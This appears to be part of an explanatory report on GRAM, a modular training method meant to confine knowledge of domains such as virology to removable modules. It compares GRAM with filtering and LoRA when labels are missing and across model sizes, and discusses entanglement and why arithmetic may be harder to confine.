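### When half the labels are missing

In all of these experiments, every document had the correct label. Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment with 400-million-weight models after removing the labels from half of the data. Filtering and LoRA had to treat the unlabelled half as general text. GRAM kept the core and all four modules active on that half and updated them all.

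| Half the labels missing (compute ratio) | General text | Removed domains | Removed domains after fine-tuning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GRAM | 0.957 | 0.600 | 0.760 |
| Filtering | 0.986 | 0.851 | 0.851 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.986 | 0.854 | 0.857 |

Filtering failed because the model stored what it learned from domain text that the filter missed in its shared weights. Absorption probably protected GRAM by drawing most of what the model learned from unlabelled virology papers into the virology module.

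Fine-tuning shrank GRAM's advantage over filtering from 0.25 to 0.09, so a good deal of the removed knowledge was still easy to recover. The researchers also had to make the modules much narrower to get this result. They dropped labels at random, whereas a real classifier is more likely to miss particular kinds of document, such as a virology discussion in a cookery forum, and a module that has never trained on anything similar may not absorb them. Roland and colleagues leave such non-random errors to future work.

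### From 50 million to 5 billion weights

Roland and colleagues trained GRAM models of seven sizes, using more training data for the larger models, to test whether separation persists as models grow. The scores below are for profiles that kept only virology.

| Compute ratio on removed domains | 50M weights | 800M | 5B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Filtering | 0.665 | 0.491 | 0.419 |
| GRAM | 0.704 | 0.494 | 0.420 |
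| Filtering, after fine-tuning | 1.051 | 0.579 | 0.449 |
| GRAM, after fine-tuning | 1.089 | 0.613 | 0.448 |

GRAM's results were close to those of filtering, and with both methods the gap to the baseline widened as the models grew. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text, while large ones learn more domain-specific knowledge. They also note that a larger model with a domain removed still predicts that domain better than a smaller one does.

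The resistance to fine-tuning is less impressive than the table suggests, because the attack used about half a million tokens per domain whatever the model's size. That was 22% of the domain's training text for the smallest model but only 0.2% for the largest, so the attack became relatively weaker as the models grew. An attacker who fine-tuned on more text would probably recover more of the removed skill.

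GRAM's jump to 1.51 on virology, the retained domain, at 5 billion weights is an artefact. The researchers had changed how they combined gradients from several batches without reducing the extra sampling of domain text that compensated for the old method. They trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes.

### Why arithmetic may be harder to confine

The first limitation Roland and colleagues give is entanglement. If an unwanted ability overlaps heavily with wanted ones, every method, including filtering, may fail to separate them cleanly. Cybersecurity already shows the difficulty, since a model trained without the cybersecurity papers still scored above 0.7 on them.

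Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested the effect of entanglement directly in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six copies of a 254-million-weight model on Wikipedia and applied SGTM for 0% to 100% of the training steps. The more steps used SGTM, the further apart the model's internal representations of biology and other subjects became. They left the reserved weights in place and removed biology from each copy with three ordinary unlearning methods.

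With two of the unlearning methods, RMU and a form of gradient ascent, the least entangled copies lost about a quarter as much performance on other subjects as the most entangled copy did for the same amount of forgetting. With the third method, the most entangled copy lost only 1.3 times as much as the least entangled ones, and the error ranges overlapped. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that SGTM may have changed more than the entanglement, but the data and the unlearning methods were the same for every copy.

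Arithmetic is probably more entangled than any of GRAM's domains, though none of these teams tried to put it in a module. Three of the four domains are bodies of knowledge found mostly in specialist papers, which makes them easy to label. Arithmetic appears in many kinds of text, including recipes, news reports, bills and code, and a core trained to predict such text will learn to calculate unless someone labels nearly all of it. Coding and arithmetic also share some mechanisms, so separate modules for them might each depend on what the other contains.

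Labelling would be hard even with a very good classifier. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that filtering single tokens works better than filtering whole documents, and that the advantage grows with model size. But its classifier identifies tokens related to a subject, which are not necessarily the tokens that improve a capability. The two sets are probably mostly the same for virology, but they may not be for arithmetic, because models seem to learn mathematical methods partly from code.

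Absorption could help, since a module that learned to calculate from labelled problems might also take over much of the calculation in ordinary text. But the core would then depend on that module for ordinary text, and switching the module off would damage tasks the developer wanted to keep.

Nobody has yet measured any of this on real tasks. Roland and colleagues used prediction loss throughout, which usually correlates with task performance but doesn't show how many GSM8K or MBPP problems a model would solve with a module off. They also don't know whether instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant, would strengthen or erode the separation GRAM creates. The risk of erosion seems greatest for coding and arithmetic, because instruction data usually contain many examples of both, and any unlabelled ones would train the core directly. Anthropic has not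 used GRAM in any of its Claude models.
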